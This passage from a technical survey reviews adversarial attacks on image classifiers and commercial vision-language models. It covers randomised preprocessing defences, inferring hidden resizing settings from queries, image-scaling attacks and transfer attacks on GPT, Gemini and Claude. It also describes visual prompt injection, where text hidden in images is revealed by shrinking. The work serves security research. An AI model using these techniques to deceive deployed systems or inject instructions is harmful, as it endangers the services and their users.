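| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

The networks that resisted the attack completely were almost useless, since guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy. After training, every attack worked better. But the networks trained with more noise were still harder to steer, so training removed only some of the protection, whereas it removes all of it in the one-number model. Training on noise can make a network itself less sensitive to small changes, and Gao and colleagues accept that randomised smoothing, which uses noise, can guarantee that a particular answer will survive any change below a certain size. However, smoothing lowers accuracy, which was 57 percent on ImageNet for the network they used at a noise level of 0.5.

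Their criticism of DiffPure rests on the same reasoning. DiffPure adds noise, which reduces invariance, then uses a diffusion model to restore that invariance, so they expect a perfect diffusion model to give no protection. They could not test this because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their graphics card. They pointed out that DiffPure's designers had tested it with only 100 attack steps and 20 to 30 samples per step. The transfer attack CDA later succeeded against DiffPure, which supports their suspicion that those tests were too weak.

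### Attackers who can only send queries

All of this applies to attackers who can compute gradients through the network and know the range of the random settings. Gao and colleagues say that random preprocessing does hinder an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can send only a few queries. Such an attacker changes an image slightly, checks the network's answer and keeps changes that help. Random preprocessing makes the answers noisy, and the attacker also needs an image that fools the network on most draws of the random settings, not just one.

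The noise can force an attacker to make many more queries. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a change to an image has raised the chance of a wrong answer from 50 to 55 percent. If the service returns only a label, they need about 800 queries each for the original and the changed image before the expected difference is twice its standard error. With fixed preprocessing, one query shows which side of the decision boundary an image is on.

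The literature on defences has less evidence for this than it has on white-box attacks. Gao and colleagues make the claim in their discussion and in a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), but they ran no query attacks. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) also says that randomised defences work against black-box and grey-box attacks and fail against white-box ones, but this comes from earlier work. The contest is more direct evidence that unexpected random layers obstruct attackers, though those attackers could not send queries.

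Defenders combine predictions over many random draws to improve accuracy, but this also gives attackers steadier answers. Xie and colleagues' contest entry averaged over 30 draws, and Gao and colleagues took a vote over 500 in their main experiments. *Stochastic Security* treats the average over all draws as the true classifier, and that classifier is not random. Gao and colleagues consider it possible for an attacker to work out the range of transformations from queries and then average over it on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the range.

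## Inferring the preprocessing from queries

An attacker who can query a system with fixed preprocessing can first identify the setting and then attack that one configuration, rather than prepare for every plausible setting. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this approach on image classifiers that return only a label. A single preprocessing step made existing attacks up to seven times weaker, and identifying the step restored most or all of the lost strength.

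### How preprocessing wastes queries

Label-only attacks usually start from an image that the system already misclassifies and move it closer to the original picture, keeping it just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. One of the strongest, HopSkipJump, chooses its direction by adding small random patterns u₁, …, u_B to the current image. It records s = +1 for each pattern that leaves the label wrong and s = −1 for each that makes it right. The average

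(1/B) Σ s_b · u_b

then points roughly in the direction in which errors become more likely.

This only works if the random patterns reach the network. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels per side keeps about one pixel in 21, and two patterns that differ only in the discarded pixels always get the same answer. Rounding also wastes queries, because a faint enough pattern leaves the rounded image unchanged.

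Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect on a ResNet-18 classifier with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and 5,000 queries per picture. They tried several tuning settings for each attack and reported the best result. The table gives the mean Euclidean size of the change that untargeted HopSkipJump needed to cause a misclassification, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A smaller number means a stronger attack.

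| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Centre crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

In the three resizing rows, the unaware attack needs a change 4.3 to 4.6 times as large as the aware one. Resizing shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 4.57. A change also becomes 4.57 times as large when the attacker spreads it evenly over the whole picture instead of confining it to the pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing keeps. The ratio follows the shrinkage at other sizes as well. For nearest-neighbour resizing from 512 pixels, each side shrinks by a factor of 2.29 and the ratio is 2.25.

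Neither more queries nor a better algorithm made up for not knowing the preprocessing. QEBA, a targeted attack, stopped improving after about 10,000 queries. With nearest-neighbour resizing, its unaware version needed changes about 4.5 to 4.8 times as large as the aware version's at every query limit from 500 to 50,000. On the same system, the weakest aware attack needed a mean change of 5.8, while the strongest unaware attack needed 16.5.

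### Attacking through a known setting

With cropping and resizing, an attacker who knows the setting can avoid the preprocessing during the search by shrinking the image to the network's input size before sending it. The system leaves an image of that size unchanged, so an ordinary attack works as if there were no preprocessing. The attacker then needs a full-size image that shrinks to the adversarial one and differs as little as possible from the original.

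For linear resizing, this has an exact solution. Let M be the resizing matrix and Δ the change the attacker wants in the small picture. The smallest change to the large picture that produces it is

δ = M⁺Δ

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a matrix that picks the shortest of the many possible solutions.

Suppose resizing averages two pixels, 100 and 140, into one, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The resized pixel is 110, and the attacker wants 115. The attacker could raise only the first pixel, by 6.7, or only the second, by 20. The smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, raises both in proportion to their weights, by 6 and 2, and has length 6.3. The new pixels are 106 and 142, which resize to 0.75 · 106 + 0.25 · 142 = 115.

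The formula also explains why the aware attack still needs a perturbation of 6.0 under bilinear resizing. Each output pixel is a weighted average of four input pixels. Raising the output by 1 requires an input change of Euclidean size 1 if a single pixel has all the weight, and 2 if all four have equal weight, because each must then rise by 1. The measured increase, from 3.6 to 6.0, is a factor of about 1.7, which lies between these limits. An attacker with full knowledge of the system would face the same increase, so it does not come from having to infer the setting.

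According to the paper, this method always beats the unaware attack, but the reported results include exceptions. With bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, HopSkipJump needed a change of 6.1 with the method and 5.1 without it. The search minimises the change to the resized picture, which is not quite the same as minimising the change to the original file. Such a mild reduction also leaves little waste to avoid.

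Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method, because the attacker cannot send the network an arbitrary image. Sitawarin and colleagues apply the known preprocessing to each random pattern before sending it, so they know which part survives. They estimate the gradient from the surviving parts and backpropagate it through a smooth version of the preprocessing. This method also works for resizing, and lowered the mean change to 3.4 in the 256-pixel case.

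With JPEG compression, the aware attack needed a smaller change than on the classifier with no preprocessing (1.5 instead of 3.6). Compression enlarges some changes, as the earlier JPEG example showed, and an attacker who knows the compression can look for those. The compressed pictures may also start closer to the decision boundary.

Real systems combine several preprocessing steps, and knowing the steps helped proportionally less in these cases. When nearest-neighbour resizing was the only step, knowing it reduced the change that targeted QEBA needed from 90.5 to 19.4. For a chain that resized from 1024 to 256 pixels, cropped to 224 and rounded to 8 bits, knowing every step reduced the change from 122.4 to 97.9. With JPEG at quality 60 instead of rounding, the change fell from 283.1 to 153.7.

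### Finding the setting by guess and check

The loss of information that wastes queries also lets an attacker test a guess about the preprocessing. The attacker uses the guess to compute a second image that differs from the first but should become identical to it after preprocessing. If the guess is right, the system must give both images the same label. If it is wrong, the two images usually still differ slightly after preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues start from images so close to a decision boundary that this slight difference is likely to flip the label. They reject a guess when a label flips, and accept it when the labels stay the same over enough trials that a wrong guess would have at most a 1 percent chance of passing.

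They tested this on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because they could check their answers against the published settings. Each row covers ten randomly chosen models.

| What the attacker has to find | Queries needed (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a short list of common settings | 48.7 ± 6.8 |
| Centre crop of any size | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
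| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |

The short list combines seven sizes with bilinear and bicubic interpolation. Finding the starting images takes about 40 queries, and trying the 14 combinations adds very few. An arbitrary size takes far more queries because the attacker has to try sizes one after another, and the total depends on how soon the right one comes up. Crops take few queries because each answer shows whether the guess was too large or too small, which allows a binary search.

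Even 632 queries are only 13 percent of the 5,000 that the attack then uses on a single picture, and Sitawarin and colleagues need to run the extraction just once per system.

The method can only find a setting that is on the attacker's list. Listing an interpolation method by name may not be specific enough, since libraries implement the same method differently. To attack production AI systems, the security firm Trail of Bits had to identify both the algorithm and the implementation in each one (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025). The test also assumes that the same image always gets the same label, but random preprocessing can change the label even when the attacker's guess is right.

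Queries can reveal more than the preprocessing. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) infers properties of the network itself, such as its number of convolutional layers, without access to its training data. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) infers how commercial vision-language models divide a picture into patches.

### Image-scaling attacks

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is not believing*, introduced image-scaling attacks, which hide one picture inside a larger one. They found a system's resizing method by trying the attack with each standard method and input size until one worked, which took hundreds of queries. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to resizing methods that give most of the weight to a few pixels, so an attacker needs to replace only those pixels. Quiring and colleagues proposed filtering those pixels before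 resizing and reported that this prevents every variant of the attack.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the resizing step to hide an adversarial change rather than a whole second picture. Their version of HopSkipJump draws each random pattern at the network's input size and maps it back to the large picture, so that every query changes pixels that affect the network's input. They tested it on 672-pixel pictures that OpenCV's linear method shrank to 224 pixels. They divided the size of each change by three, the shrinkage ratio, to make changes comparable across picture sizes. With 10,000 queries, the change was 0.45 with the new sampling and 1.42 without it, a ratio of 3.2, which is again close to the shrinkage ratio.

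They also attacked Tencent's commercial image-labelling service, whose resizing method Xiao and colleagues had already identified. Within a fixed perturbation budget, the attack succeeded on 51.7 percent of pictures after 3,000 queries each, compared with 21.8 percent for an ordinary attack on small pictures. The queries cost $1.18 per picture.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz then tested five defences against image-scaling attacks. Three try to detect altered pictures, and two filter the picture before resizing. The researchers count a defence as beaten if an attack through the resizing step still does better than an attack on small pictures. By this standard, they beat four of the five.

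One of the four is a median filter, which replaces each important pixel with the median of the pixels around it. For example, five neighbouring pixels with values 98, 100, 101, 103 and 140 have a median of 101. To hide part of a different picture, an attacker might need a median of 140, which means raising two pixels by 39 and 37. An adversarial change may only need a median of 103, which the attacker can get by raising one pixel by 2. The filter therefore makes a whole picture hard to hide but does little against small changes. With 10,000 queries, the attack through the filter needed a change of 1.24, compared with 0.45 without a defence and 1.78 for small pictures.

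The remaining defence replaces each important pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. Ordinary EOT would have to query the system many times for every trial image. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz instead averaged the preprocessing on their own computer, which took no extra queries. They worked out that random filtering followed by resizing is equivalent, on average, to averaging all the pixels in each window. Their method differs slightly from EOT as defined earlier because it computes the network's output for the average image rather than the average of its outputs for many images.

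The calculation showed why they could not beat the defence. When every pixel has equal weight, an attacker has no important pixels in which to hide a change. Attacks computed with full knowledge of the system confirmed this for the random filter, OpenCV's area resizing and PIL's linear resizing, which widens its filter as the picture shrinks. The network behind the resizing step stays as vulnerable as before, but the attacker gains nothing extra from the large picture.

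Quiring, Müller and Rieck later developed stronger detectors in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023). These reliably find attacks that replace the whole scaled picture, even when the attacker adapts to them, and perform well when only small parts change. Such local changes are still easier to detect than the faint changes that got past the older detectors.

Vision-language models have renewed interest in these attacks, because a picture can now conceal written instructions. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made text that models did not recover at 512 × 512 pixels but could read after extreme shrinking. The attack succeeded 17.7 percent of the time when they shrank the pictures to 128 pixels and 5.6 percent at 336 pixels, so an attacker has to know that the system shrinks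 pictures heavily. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusts its pictures in response to the model's output, and succeeded 84.5 percent of the time across several scaling factors on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1 percent for attacks that did not adapt. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the picture that the model receives.

### Different pictures that reach the model as the same input

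*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) constructs pairs of pictures that look different to people but are bit-for-bit identical once a vision-language model's software has processed them. This is the reverse of an image-scaling attack, which shows the model something that people do not see. The pairs are meant for measuring models rather than attacking them, since when a model fails on such a pair, the difference never reached it.

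For example, suppose bilinear resizing with a widened filter halves an image. Each output pixel is a weighted average of four neighbours, with weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the filter moves two pixels at a time. If an attacker adds the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) to the four pixels under one position of the filter, that output changes by (1 − 9 + 9 − 1)/8 = 0. The output to the left covers only the first two changed pixels, with weights of 3/8 and 1/8, so it changes by (3 − 3)/8 = 0. The output to the right does not change either. The attacker can multiply the pattern by 20, making it plainly visible in the original image, without changing the resized image.

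Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that all the usual resizing methods, which use whole-number weights internally, have such vanishing patterns whenever they shrink a picture. But a pattern is usable only if its values fit into the 0 to 255 range. For bicubic resizing to half size, the largest value in a pattern can be as low as 3, but for a reduction by a factor of 1.5, it must exceed five billion.

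They used only the resizing settings, without the model's weights or any queries, to determine which of 20 bicubic configurations allow their construction. It works for 17, all with whole-number reduction factors, and is impossible for the other three. Collisions may still occur in those three, because rounding can also make two particular pictures identical.

They then built 45 pairs for three models, and all 45 matched exactly after processing, while none of the 147 control attempts did. A model must respond the same way to both pictures in a pair, so if the correct answers differ, its average accuracy on the pair is exactly 50 percent. One of the three models receives enlarged tiles, which its software shrinks by a factor of two, and a thumbnail shrunk by a factor of six. Here too, suiting two configurations at once takes a larger change. A pattern that vanishes at both scales had to change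 pixels by up to 140 grey levels, compared with 60 for one that only had to vanish at half size.

Such pairs are hard to produce from everyday pictures. None of 200 benchmark pictures had an original size that would be reduced by a whole-number factor. After the researchers resized them all to a suitable size, 48 produced matching pairs at the standard contrast, and only 8 of those had clearly legible marks. JPEG compression on the way to the model can also undo a match.

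Guess and check relies on these collisions, but a colliding pair cannot always identify the resizing method. The pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) vanishes under both bilinear and bicubic resizing to half size, so a pair built from it cannot distinguish the two. It does not vanish under Lanczos resizing, so the same pair could rule out Lanczos.

### Inferring or averaging

The two strategies suit attackers with different kinds of access.

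| | Averaging over settings | Inferring the setting first |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Gradients from the target network or a similar surrogate | Answers to many queries |
| Queries before the attack | None | About 50 to 630 per preprocessing step in the tests on classifiers |
| Real setting missing from the list | The attack may still work, usually less well | No guess should pass, unless one behaves almost identically |
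| Setting changes later | The attack can survive if it covered the new setting | The attacker has to infer the setting again |
| Many pictures | Extra computation, and often some lost strength, for every picture | One set of queries serves them all |

An attacker who can only send queries cannot directly average the loss over all candidate settings, because a query returns the answer only under the real one. Such an attacker would have to compute the averaged attack on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. An attacker who has the network's weights but gets only one submission cannot test guesses about the setting.

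Inference is more efficient for someone who wants to alter thousands of pictures for one service, but the resulting pictures are closely fitted to that service. With nearest-neighbour resizing, for example, a new image size may discard the pixels that the attacker changed. Averaging is more practical for someone who posts protected photographs online, because that person can neither query every system that might collect the photographs nor replace them when a system changes.

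None of these experiments compares inference with an averaged attack, so the fall from 16.5 to 3.7 does not show how much better inference is than averaging. Sitawarin and colleagues compare attackers who know the preprocessing with attackers who ignore it. They also test the sampling method of Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, but that method averages over the random draws of a defence the attacker already knows, not over settings the attacker is unsure of. The unaware attack also differs from the wrong-guess attack (M) in earlier sections, because it gets its answers from the real system and eventually finds an image that works there, though with a larger change.

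In one of Sitawarin and colleagues' tuning experiments, QEBA drew its random patterns at low resolution and enlarged them. Coarse patterns survive most kinds of resizing, so an attacker can use them without knowing the setting. With nearest-neighbour resizing, they reduced the change needed by the unaware attack from 138.7 to 90.5. The aware attack needed 19.4, so coarse patterns closed about 40 percent of the gap. They reduce wasted queries, but most of the change still falls on pixels that the system discards.

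Averaging over a short list should do better than that. If four equally vulnerable candidate sizes keep no pixels in common, their gradients are at right angles, and the change must be √4 = 2 times as large as for one known size, as in the earlier linear example. That would raise the aware attack's 3.7 to about 7.4, compared with 16.5 for the unaware attack. This is a rough estimate, since real candidates share some pixels and the attacker would also need a good surrogate for the network.

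An attacker with both gradients and queries can combine the strategies, for example by inferring the image size and averaging over JPEG qualities that might change between uploads. Newer label-only attacks already combine queries with surrogate models. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) uses surrogates to improve its gradient estimates from queries, and an attacker could average the surrogate's part of the estimate over several settings.

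## Tests on deployed vision-language models

Companies that sell access to vision-language models publish little about which network processes an uploaded image or how their software preprocesses it, so an attacker usually knows neither. Because of this secrecy, researchers who measure how often an attack works on a service can seldom tell whether the network or the preprocessing weakened it.

### Patches and resolution

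The encoder in these models is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into non-overlapping square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a token by multiplying its pixel values by the same matrix of learned weights. A pixel's contribution therefore depends on its position within its patch. If an attacker fits a pattern to 14-pixel patches and the real encoder uses 16-pixel ones, most of the pattern lands in the wrong positions. When the two grids start in the same corner, their lines coincide only every 112 pixels.

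Patch size is part of the network because the patch-embedding matrix needs a weight for every pixel in a patch. An attacker who doesn't know the patch size therefore usually lacks the encoder's weights too. Resolution is set during preprocessing. A fixed-resolution system resizes every picture to one size, such as 512 × 512 pixels, which makes 1,024 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A dynamic-resolution system keeps the picture near its original size and lets the number of patches vary, so a 1024 × 1024 picture makes 4,096 patches.

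When the fixed-resolution system halves that large picture, opposite changes to neighbouring pixels can cancel out, as in the retrieval example. The dynamic system passes these changes on to the model, though such systems may also have to resample a picture slightly. A width of 1,024 pixels holds 73 patches of 14 pixels with 2 left over, so the software has to resize, pad or crop. As the face experiments showed, moving the sampling positions by half a pixel can ruin a fine pattern.

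### Counting errors that reveal the patch size

In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues inferred these settings from a task that people find trivial. They showed models a six-by-six grid of randomly coloured cells and asked for the size of the grid. If the encoder uses 16-pixel patches and each cell is 48 pixels wide, every patch lies inside one cell and has a single colour, and the borders between cells fall exactly between patches. If the cells are 50 pixels wide, many patches contain a border. The models counted much worse when the borders fell between patches, so accuracy dropped whenever the cell width was a multiple of the patch size. The spacing of these drops reveals the patch size.

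Hu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of edge information. But the tokens together still contain every colour in the grid, so a model could count the cells by comparing neighbouring tokens. The errors suggest that models rely heavily on edges inside patches.

If the system resizes every image to the same size, its errors reveal only the ratio of resolution to patch size. For GPT-4o the ratio was 32, which fits both 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches and 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches. Hu and colleagues chose 512 because the model's answers were most consistent with that size.

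| Model | Resolution | Inferred patch size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | dynamic | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | dynamic | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | dynamic | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | dynamic | 16 |
| GPT-4o | fixed, 512 × 512 | 16 |

The Qwen models are open, so anyone can compare the inferred values with the published configuration. The method also identified the correct resolution for InternVL 3.5, an open model that resizes pictures to 448 pixels. The study has no such check for GPT and Claude. A service can also process the same file in more than one way. For example, the high setting of the "detail" option in OpenAI's interface adds closer crops of the picture. Hu and colleagues used the low setting by default, so the 512-pixel result mainly describes that setting.

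The full measurements took about 48,000 pictures per model, although the effect was already visible with about 8,000. Identifying a classifier's preprocessing took far fewer queries, but that method only works if the model gives the same answer each time it gets the same input. Commercial language models can vary their answers even at their least random setting. Averaging counting errors over many pictures can still show a pattern.

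Hu and colleagues assume that the system does not crop pictures and that it maps square pictures to square pictures. They say it may be impossible to identify the settings if the system chooses crops based on content, processes pictures at several scales or resizes them at random. As defences, they suggest random preprocessing and encoders that divide the picture with convolutional layers.

### An attack fitted to one model's preprocessing

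Hu and colleagues then tested whether the inferred settings help an attacker. They took 1,000 images from the 2017 contest, each with a chosen wrong class, and computed changes of at most 8 grey levels on three surrogate encoders. The baseline attack averaged the loss over the surrogates and over random crops and flips. The fitted attacks minimised

L(target) − 0.5 · L(other)

where L(target) is the surrogates' loss after the picture has gone through the target's inferred preprocessing, and L(other) is the loss after the other model's preprocessing. The minus sign rewards the attack for failing on the other model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 described the resulting pictures, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each description matched the chosen class. Two earlier attacks, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, served as comparisons.

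| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| AnyAttack | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| Average over surrogates and random augmentation | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Fitted to GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Fitted to Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

The fitted attacks gained 8 points on GPT-4o and 5 on Claude 3.7. These gains do not isolate the effect of knowing the preprocessing, because the fitted attacks also included the second term, a penalty. The penalty probably uses up some of the perturbation budget, in which case knowing the preprocessing would help more on its own. But the penalty could also have helped by steering the optimiser in some other way. Testing an attack with the right preprocessing and no penalty would separate the two effects. The baseline also did not average over several plausible resolutions, so the experiment cannot show whether an attacker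 needs to infer the resolution or could prepare for a few.

Success depended far more on which model was attacked than on which model the attack was fitted to. According to the paper, fitting the attack to Claude reverses which model is more vulnerable, but that attack still succeeded over three times as often on GPT-4o. The inferred patch size probably contributed little to these results, since the formula changes only the preprocessing applied before the surrogates, not their own patches.

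The gains may also be less certain than they appear, because the test may have used 200 images rather than 1,000. All six success rates for the study's own attacks end in .5, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 images but is much less surprising with 200, where every rate is a multiple of 0.5%. If there were 200 images, the gain on Claude amounts to ten of them.

### Changing the resolution during the attack

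*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models with an attack called PRAF, which alters a photograph so that an encoder's activations resemble those for a second photograph, the target. For the first third of the 300 steps, the attacker shrinks the target to 56 × 56 pixels and enlarges it again, which leaves only its coarse layout. The next third uses 112 × 112 pixels, and the last uses the full 224 × 224. The attack averages over five surrogate encoders, crops pictures at random and changes each pixel by at most 16 grey levels.

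PRAF changes the resolution of only the picture that the attacker imitates. Wang, Ma and colleagues do not vary the resolution of the system under attack, so PRAF does not average over possible configurations of that system. On 100 image pairs and five models, leaving out the coarse stages lowered the average success rate from 81.4 to 77.6 percent. The rate fell for all five models, though on GPT-5.4 the difference was a single image. Leaving out the matching of activations from intermediate layers had a larger effect, lowering the average to 62.8 percent.

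In the main test, each model wrote a one-sentence description of each of the 1,000 altered photographs and each of the 1,000 targets. A language model scored the similarity of each pair of descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if the score exceeded 0.5. The table also shows results at stricter thresholds and results for M-Attack, the older method that PRAF builds on.

| Model | M-Attack, above 0.5 | PRAF, above 0.5 | PRAF, above 0.7 | PRAF, above 0.9 |
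|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% | 73.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% | 31.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% | 49.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% | 41.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% | 41.9% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% | 49.6% | 9.5% |

The attacker used the same pictures for every model, without knowing any model's resolution or encoder. With a budget of 16 grey levels, the attack still worked on most pictures. The study has no white-box attack for comparison, so it is unknown how much the missing information weakened the attack.

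OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer newer models than the commercial ones tested, and the results cannot safely be extrapolated to them. GPT-5.4 resisted PRAF better than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 better than Gemini 2.5, but Claude 4.7 was more vulnerable than Claude 4.6.

In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) do vary the altered picture itself. They worked with older models that match pictures to captions, and allowed changes of 8 grey levels. Each attack also changes a word in the caption, so the figures do not measure the effect of the picture alone. The next table shows attacks computed on the ALBEF model, for one of the two search directions.

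| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sizes (SGA) | 100% | 89.7% | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| SGA with shuffled and rotated blocks | 100% | 94.2% | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' attack | 100% | 97.3% | 74.9% | 77.0% |

SGA already averages over several image sizes. All three attacks in the table use several sizes, so the table does not show what resizing contributes. Cutting the image into blocks, then shuffling and rotating them, raised success on the transformer version of CLIP by 25 percentage points when ALBEF was the surrogate. Success on ALBEF itself did not visibly fall, but a loss could easily be hidden because the white-box attack succeeds every time. The gain was smaller when the surrogate was the convolutional CLIP, where the same changes raised success on ALBEF only from 15.5 to 24.2 percent.

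### Known and unknown encoders

Commercial services hide so much at once that the effect of the encoder is easier to measure on open models. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of the open model LLaVA that share a language model but use different vision encoders. The encoders included the standard CLIP encoder, which has no training against attacks, and FARE, which is the same encoder after some training on adversarial examples. They also included AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two large encoders trained on such examples at a much larger scale.

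Malik and colleagues scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match captions written by people, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels.

| Attack computed on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126 | 118 | 108 | 110 |
| CLIP | 2 | 114 | 108 | 110 |
| FARE | 45 | 19 | 105 | 105 |
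| AdvXL-H | 112 | 97 | 44 | 95 |
| AdvXL-G | 114 | 100 | 93 | 47 |

The white-box results are on the diagonal. An attack computed on CLIP nearly destroyed the CLIP version's captions but barely affected those of the other three, although all four versions share a language model and the attacker had computed gradients through it. Having most of the system in common therefore helped the attacker little when the encoder differed.

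Malik and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer well within a family of encoders, but the results in the table are mixed. Attacks computed on FARE transferred well to CLIP, but those computed on CLIP barely affected FARE. Between the two AdvXL encoders, a transferred attack had only about a quarter of the white-box effect. The asymmetry between FARE and CLIP suggests that an attacker who does not know how an encoder was trained should include a hardened encoder from the same family among the surrogates. Each of these attacks used only one surrogate, so the table does not show how much of the lost effect averaging over several encoders would recover.

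Wang, Ma and colleagues added two surrogates to M-Attack's ensemble of three CLIP encoders: DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and the encoder of the small model InternVL3-1B. M-Attack's mean success rate on six open models rose from 56 to 68 percent. The largest gain was 23 points, on InternVL3-78B, a much larger model in the same series as InternVL3-1B. Being related to a surrogate does not consistently predict a large gain, though, because InternVL3.5-14B, another relative, gained only 7.5 points, less than any of the unrelated models. PRAF reached 88 percent with the same five surrogates, so the remaining 20 points of its lead over M-Attack come from its optimisation, not its choice of encoders.

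A developer can also put several encoders inside one model. Malik and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had full access to the model. On the same caption test, under a single attack at 8 grey levels, LLaVA scored 8 with CLIP, 76 with AdvXL-G and 11 with both. Adding the robust encoder, AdvXL-G, hardly protected the model while the weak one, CLIP, remained. An attacker who knows only the weak encoder might do nearly as well, but they did not test this.

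White-box tests of these models can also be weak. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) computed attacks through the vision encoder alone, which on one model took about 100 seconds instead of more than 20 minutes. With pixel changes limited to about 13 grey levels, the attacks changed the meaning of the description on at least 93 percent of images for each of four open models, but produced a description chosen by the attacker on only 2 to 41 percent.

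Zini and colleagues' white-box attack made Qwen2.5-VL-3B produce a chosen description at a rate of 9 percent, which rose to only 25 percent with a budget of 51 grey levels. PRAF, without access to the target's encoder, succeeded on 86 percent of images for the 7B version of the same model with a budget of 16. The two studies used different images and judges, but a white-box attack should not do so much worse than a transfer attack. Zini and colleagues took 50 steps and matched all of the encoder's output values, whereas PRAF took 300 and matched summary tokens and selected patches. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps with full access to the CLIP version of LLaVA and produced the chosen caption nearly every time with only 4 grey levels, though they tested just 25 pictures and three captions. Weak optimisation probably explains the low rates in Zini and colleagues' study more than the robustness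 of the models does.

Malik and colleagues also tried random noise as a defence for the CLIP version. Adding noise to each picture raised its scores under attack from near zero to roughly those of models with robust encoders, even when the attacker used EOT over the noise. They call this a black-box test because the attacker did not know the exact noise drawn, but the attacker had the network's weights. They also say the protection does not hold against a fully white-box attacker who adapts to it, which is consistent with the history of randomised defences for classifiers.

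### What an outside test cannot control

Two of these studies tested AnyAttack on GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of 36.3 percent with a budget of 8 grey levels, while Wang, Ma and colleagues measured 0.9 percent with a budget of 16. The studies used different images, targets and definitions of success, and perhaps ran the attack differently. They may also have tested different versions of GPT-4o, since a developer can change a model or the software in front of it without changing the name. Nobody outside the company can rule that out afterwards, but testers can at least alternate the attacks they compare so that an update affects them all.

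Services may also filter or recompress images. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered PRAF's average success rate on four open models from 88.6 to 70.1 percent. The rate fell by 27.5 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 7.4 on LLaVA-1.6. A hidden compression step could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, even if the two services' encoders were equally vulnerable.

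Safety filters also make failed attacks hard to interpret. In Hu and colleagues' test, an attack succeeded only if the judge matched the description to the attacker's class alone. Refusals, correct descriptions and descriptions that mentioned both objects all counted as failures. Claude 3.7's low attack success rates could come from any mixture of these. Counting them separately would show whether the encoder resisted the attack or another part of the service intervened.

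Randomness in a model's answers has little effect on an average over 1,000 pictures, but like random preprocessing, it helps an attacker who can submit the same picture several times. A test that sends each picture only once cannot measure how much it helps, because it does not measure how often each picture works.

The results also depend on the judge, usually another language model. For PRAF on GPT-4o, raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the success rate from 92.5 to 20.6 percent for the same pictures and answers. The scoring instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or lack details. An attack can therefore pass the 0.5 threshold if the model describes roughly the right subject, while 0.9 requires a description nearly identical in meaning.

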